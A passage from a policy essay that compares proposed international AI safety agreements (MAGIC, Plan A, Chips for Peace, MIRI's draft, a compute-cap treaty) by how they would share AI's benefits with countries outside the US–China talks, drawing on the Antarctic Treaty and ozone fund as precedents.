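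### Leaving a question open and freezing it

If two countries leave a question open, each can strengthen its position while they wait. Article IV prevented this for legal claims by providing that no activity could improve them. Countries could still build larger stations or become richer, but this did little harm in Antarctica, because a larger station gave its owner no power to take the continent.

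An AI safety accord could postpone distributive questions while letting the leading state keep improving its models. If the accord copied Article IV and declared that progress made in the meantime created no new rights, this would do little for other countries, because the leader's advantage would come from what its systems could do, not from a legal title. To have the effect Article IV had, the accord would need to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

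In Moorhouse's model, the laggard loses most of its leverage as the leader's chance of winning rises from 80% to 99%. If both sides froze their capabilities when that chance was 80%, the laggard could bargain for as much after the freeze as before it.

A freeze also preserves the inequality that exists when it begins. The UN had about 82 members in 1959 and 159 by 1984, and Article IV bars newcomers that join the treaty from making territorial claims like those Norway and Argentina kept. A permanent halt to frontier AI development would stop other countries from falling further behind, but it would likewise let the leading states keep the systems they had already built.

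## Benefit sharing in proposed AI safety agreements

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several agreements that would halt or slow frontier AI development worldwide. Like the Antarctic freeze, these agreements would restrict what latecomers can do, so governments without frontier AI have good reason to ask what they would get for signing. One draft offers every member a share in the world's only advanced AI laboratory, while another offers nothing beyond greater safety.

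### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing. A country could receive resources for building AI, such as chips, data, skilled people or information about training methods. It could get access to finished systems through applications, an online interface for its programmers, or models that anyone can download. Or it could receive money, such as part of AI companies' profits, shares in the companies or grants from a global fund.

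These forms leave the recipient with very different amounts of leverage. Chips in a country's own data centre keep working whatever the supplier later decides. Access through an online interface can end within hours, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. A country can keep money it has already received, but promised yearly payments last only as long as the payer is willing to continue. The forms that give the recipient more leverage are generally also more dangerous to the rest of the world. A government with its own chips can train a dangerous model or let someone else do so, which is much harder with monitored access to a foreign system. Safety negotiators will therefore be most reluctant to give the benefits that make a country most independent.

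People favour sharing benefits for different reasons. Some want faster growth in poor countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues cite a projection that the number will fall only to 590 million by 2030. Others want countries to shape AI for themselves instead of depending on foreign suppliers. A leading state might also share benefits out of self-interest, to win allies, enlarge its markets or get other countries to follow safety rules. Generosity can help people who have nothing to offer in return, but it may stop when a government changes. Self-interest may be more reliable, as long as the recipient can still withhold something the giver wants.

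Dennis and colleagues also see five possible problems. Sharing may be unnecessary because markets spread AI anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries when the paper was written. Those who would have to share may have no incentive to do so. Leading states may hold back whatever they consider strategic, as they already do with advanced chips. Sharing could put dangerous capabilities in more hands or intensify a race. Finally, a powerful state could use the benefits to push a weaker one into policies that harm it.

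It is hard to give a supplier the power to withdraw benefits for enforcement without also letting it use that power for coercion. A safety agreement might cut off benefits to any country that trained a forbidden model, but a supplier such as the United States could also cut off a country that taxed an American company or voted against US positions at the UN. Weaker countries could reduce this risk by insisting that the agreement list the only grounds for withdrawing benefits, and that someone other than the supplier decide whether those grounds apply.

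Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that present trends could exclude billions of people from AI's benefits, and find no systematic way to spread AI fairly while managing its risks. GovAI's report recommends starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure in poor countries. Governments could do this immediately, without a treaty. It would help people use AI but give them no say over how others develop it.

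### Sharing as payment for safety

In strategic benefit sharing, a government shares benefits to obtain commitments from others. The United States might, for example, give its allies monitored access to its best unreleased models if they kept weaponised AI from spreading through their territory. It might also reward countries in the chip supply chain for enforcing export controls, in the hope of gaining a lead big enough that American developers could slow down and work on safety.

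Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, proposed Chips for Peace in 2024. Under the proposal, a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would share AI's benefits with one another, partly to make up for the cost of regulation, and a state that refused the rules would lose access to those benefits. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

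An exchange of this kind can continue only while the recipient values access more than what it gives up by obeying the rules, and the supplier values that obedience more than what it gives up by providing access. This could work even after the leading state stops needing foreign workers, customers or goods. If a small country could still let someone train a dangerous model on its territory, the leading state would still have a reason to offer benefits in return for that country's cooperation.

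Ordinary benefits may not be enough for a country that would have to give up its own frontier programme. China might worry that the United States would cut off the money and models once it had a decisive lead. To feel safe, China would probably want either a say in how the United States used its most advanced systems or technology good enough to protect itself. Either arrangement would involve sharing power, as in Moorhouse's model, and would face the same commitment problem.

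### Two proposals that promise a share

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a safety institution that would also distribute the benefits of AI. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computation, and they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Every country could join, with benefits "distributed equitably among signatories". The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. If the consortium later built general systems that could safely automate much of the economy, members would also divide the profits.

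Hausenloy and colleagues leave members to decide how to divide the benefits, so the hardest bargaining would come later. Until then, members would enforce the monopoly on advanced AI development by making cloud companies block large training runs and by denying chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. These tools work against a country that trains its own AI. They would do little for a member that never received its share, unless it had its own chips or data centres and could threaten to leave.

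Security would also limit how much most members could see. Every country could join MAGIC's ban, but only vetted experts would have access to the most advanced research, so a typical government would have to trust the laboratory's account of its discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative to one site. They mainly have research in mind, but a network would also make it harder for one host country to seize everything.

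Plan A, published by AI Futures Project in *AI 2040* in July 2026, is the most detailed of the recent proposals. *AI 2040* recommends this scenario but does not predict it. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies must make their AI research public, which allows dozens of developers in several countries to catch up with the leaders.

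In GovAI's terms, opening the research is a way of sharing resources, and it may be the plan's most valuable provision for sharing benefits. However, developers would not release the weights of frontier models, the numbers needed to run them. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, only two months separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence in the scenario, so a secret project that obtained the weights might reach superintelligence before anyone could react. A country could therefore learn how the best models work but would need its own developers and licensed chips to build one.

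Under Plan A, most countries would have little say in decisions. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who contributed some of the plan's text, describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander thinks this "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country could do much with AI, but calls it "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario". A country that receives its share as a gesture has little protection if the two powers change their minds.

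Host countries would have a stronger bargaining position, at least at first. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each power could quickly move against the other's data centres, but the owner would destroy them first, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. The hosts would get "monetary payments, jobs, and a share in the new AI economy", and could bargain over these before construction began. Afterwards they would find it harder to insist on payment, because the two powers would have chosen them for their inability to keep a powerful neighbour out.

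The plan is much more generous to Americans. In Alexander's account, each would receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. For about 340 million residents, the 2033 payments would total $8.5 trillion. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says the money would come from selling a limited number of permits for computing power. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs. Americans can vote in a country that runs the agreement, while people elsewhere would have to rely on what their governments had negotiated.

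### Proposals that leave most of it for later

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, has drafted a stricter agreement that offers other countries less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. Other states might join the council if they had "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Countries outside the council could expect "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" if they cooperated, and economic sanctions if they refused.

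Seats would thus go to countries with leverage, as critics of deferral would expect. The halt could last for decades and would preserve much of the existing gap between countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its owner could keep using it, but another country would not be allowed to train a new model on the same scale. Better training methods could make up some of the difference, but the agreement would also restrict research into them.

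MacAskill proposes a convention, held during a pause, that would put distribution on the agenda. To join, a country would have to pause AI development verifiably, which is easy for one with no frontier AI. But joining would not guarantee any particular result, and the leading state could resume development if the talks failed.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) is a complete draft treaty based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would initially ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and lower the limit over time. Article VII, on benefits, is a single sentence that would commit each member to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The article specifies no amount, deadline or body responsible for the measures.

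Enforcement of the ban is also partly deferred, since members would negotiate later over an agency to verify it. They would settle disputes by talking or by other peaceful means of their choice. A dissatisfied country could complain at a yearly review conference, or leave with six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The future agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The largest benefits would therefore become available just as the cap stopped restraining the leaders, and members would have only a promise of good faith that the benefits would be shared.

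In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) acknowledge that global inequality matters but exclude it from their scope, and their proposed treaty has no provisions for sharing benefits. The treaty is conditional, so developers could train large models unless national AI safety institutes, acting as auditors, found the risk unacceptable. Member states would enforce these decisions. Most of the institutes were in rich countries when the paper was written, so much of the world would depend on other governments' experts to decide what was safe.

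Scholefield and colleagues review ways to attract signatories and find benefit sharing and trade the most promising. They describe a proposal in which states that meet international safety standards would refuse to trade AI products with states that do not. A treaty without a distributive clause can therefore still need distributive terms to attract members.

The table runs from the most bundled proposal to the most deferred.

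| Proposal | What other countries would get | What signing would settle | Who could enforce their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Discoveries and a share of profits | Open membership and the principle of equity | Members together, through a mechanism they have yet to design |
| Plan A | Data centres, AI access and some wealth | The kinds of benefit | Mainly the United States and China |
| Chips for Peace | Benefits for members that obey the rules | A link between access and compliance | The states that supply the benefits |
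| MIRI's draft | Security and permitted use of AI infrastructure | Limits on AI, with benefits as an inducement | Mainly the US–China council |
| MacAskill's convention | A seat in negotiations | The agenda | Nobody until delegates reach agreement |
| Compute-cap treaty | A promise to collaborate | No amount or deadline | Nobody in particular |
| Conditional treaty | Greater safety | No distributive term | – |

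Even under the proposals near the top of the table, the countries that owe benefits would mostly control whether those benefits are delivered. None of the proposals has a remedy for missing payments as specific as the one in the ozone treaty.

### How Plan A would settle disputes

Plan A covers verification in detail. It estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and it describes how inspectors would monitor data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half a deal, because the plan has almost no procedure for deciding what governments should allow.

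The critic's main example comes from the scenario itself. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban covering both countries. More generally, the world bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

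An agreement normally limits what its parties can fight over. The critic cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Governments would want such a system before they let a rival cripple their economies by destroying their data centres. The critic doubts that one exists, because China and the United States would each reject any tiebreaker that favoured the other.

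One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well, but welcomed suggestions for a better system. The author argued that open research and mutual deterrence would be a large improvement on the present race even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. Larsen (2026) writes in a separate *Plan A* post on further work that American domestic governance is a part of the scenario the team is "especially uncertain about".

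The reply is a reasonable defence of the plan as a way to avoid catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for a country waiting for its share of AI wealth. If Mongolia complained of a late payment, the outcome would depend on Mongolia's bargaining power, which would be very small.

Another commenter went further, arguing that for any plan that protects everyone, there is a similar one that protects only the governments running it, and that those governments will prefer the second. This is the leverage objection applied to the safety agreement itself. In reply, someone conceded that advanced AI tends to concentrate power but argued that control by several governments, some of them democratic, would be far better than control by one dictator.

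### The case for a narrow first deal

Supporters of deferral can argue that there is no time for a more ambitious agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that rapid feedback in AI research, the spread of hardware and a looser chip supply chain could all make verification impossible, and that each becomes more likely the longer governments wait. Two years of arguing over a benefits fund could therefore delay a safety agreement until nobody can check whether countries are complying.

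The first deal also needs few members. Abecassis and colleagues' *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* puts the American share of AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, so an agreement between the two countries would cover about 90%.

Each country whose consent is required can veto an agreement, so adding such countries makes it less likely that all will agree. If each has a 95% chance of consenting and decides independently, two countries would both agree about 90% of the time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement between China and the 32 members of NATO. All 33 countries would consent only about 18% of the time, and the chance that all 193 UN members would consent is practically zero. Finke also warns that if the limits could be relaxed only after a certain state had joined a global AI project, that state could keep them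 in force by staying out.

This is a strong argument against giving every country a veto, but an agreement can still benefit them all. The ozone fund served more than a hundred developing countries, though only seven of them sat on its committee at a time. Plan A likewise offers other countries a share but hardly any vote. The weakness is that the countries with votes can later reduce that share.

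Proliferation is harder to solve, because the risk grows with the value of what countries share. Chips sent abroad as a reward could be used to train dangerous models if the agreement broke down. Plan A carries a similar risk even in licensed data centres. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan would build up "dry tinder", large amounts of computing power that developers could quickly redirect to a race. A supplier can reduce the risk by offering older models, systems built for one task such as drug discovery, or access that it can monitor and withdraw, but each of these precautions makes the recipient more dependent on the supplier.

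Sharing money adds less to the danger of misuse than sharing chips or models, so a safety agreement could include it more easily. Preferably, the money would take the form of an up-front transfer of shares or a fund that the recipients help control.

### What excluded countries could do

A deal between the United States and China would still affect how advantages are distributed between them. A halt deprives the leading country of an advantage it could otherwise use, and Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would give up the American technological lead. Alexander expects China to agree to Plan A partly because an enforced tie is better for China than losing.

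Friedman doubts in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this would be enough. Chinese leaders might understand the risks of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a stronger international system that exposed their research and constrained their military. Better inspections would not change their minds, because they would be objecting to how the deal divided the benefits. The critic of Plan A's dispute system adds that China might not expect to fall behind. The plan's author conceded that this would undermine China's reason to sign, though it might give the United States a stronger reason.

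The United States and China also could not ignore everyone else for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt worldwide, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A government that felt cheated by the agreement might welcome that developer.

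A country would not need a large economy to shelter a training run that reaches the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a thousand would cost roughly $31 million. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a thousand would reach the limit in about 29 days. The resulting model would not be close to the frontier of 2026. But better methods keep reducing the computation that a dangerous system needs, so the number of countries whose cooperation matters will probably grow.

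Building a frontier model would be harder to hide. Finke cites a planned construction time of 12 months for the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre, and about four months for the quickest facility so far. The two powers would have time to notice such a site and could respond with sanctions or sabotage. This limits what the host can demand, because other states would stop it by force if that were easier than meeting its demands. A leading state with a decisive strategic advantage could do so with little difficulty.

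Some countries could resist an agreement without building AI themselves. The proposals that limit computing power depend on tracking chips from the factory onwards, which requires help from Taiwan and probably from other suppliers. Alexander expects these places to cooperate because they are "client states kept on very short leashes". They may agree to admit inspectors, but Taiwan seems less likely to help China audit Taiwan's most important factories without asking for a great deal in return.

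Strategic benefit sharing, which offers countries benefits in return for their cooperation, would reward Taiwan before Malawi. A poor country with few chips, little spare electricity and no obvious use to a rogue developer has almost nothing to offer in such a deal. It would do better under rules that give every member a share, like those proposed for the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

The two powers could avoid many of the vetoes by publishing terms for later members when they signed the first deal, much as the ozone fund set aside up to $80 million for new members. Other countries would then know what they would get for joining, and the first deal would not have to wait for them. However, these countries would not have helped set the terms, and they would need some assurance that the founders could not change those terms on their own.

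Finke proposes that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Members could use each renewal to seek better distributive terms, but only if their consent still mattered. Finke also assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Those reputations matter most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke calls uncertain.

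### Diplomacy in 2026

Support for slowing frontier AI grew during 2026, but none of the measures described here would share AI's benefits. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

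The US–China talks have also focused on safety and control. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Trump gave no details, and the reported points included no commitments to countries outside the talks.

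China has pressed for wider access to AI in other forums. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by China, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. A year later the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, issued a statement on AI governance that called for fairer access to the technology. Neither document obliges anyone to provide chips, models or money. GovAI's report suggested that a more specific discussion could take place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the intended recipients would also be present.

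Wider access to American AI could help the United States secure market share against China and build support for American-led rules, according to GovAI. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also describes the rivalry between the two countries as a major influence on who gets the technology. While they compete, a government in Africa or Southeast Asia can ask each for a better offer than the other's. A US–China safety agreement that ended the competition would weaken that bargaining position, so the government has reason to seek firm terms before the two countries sign.
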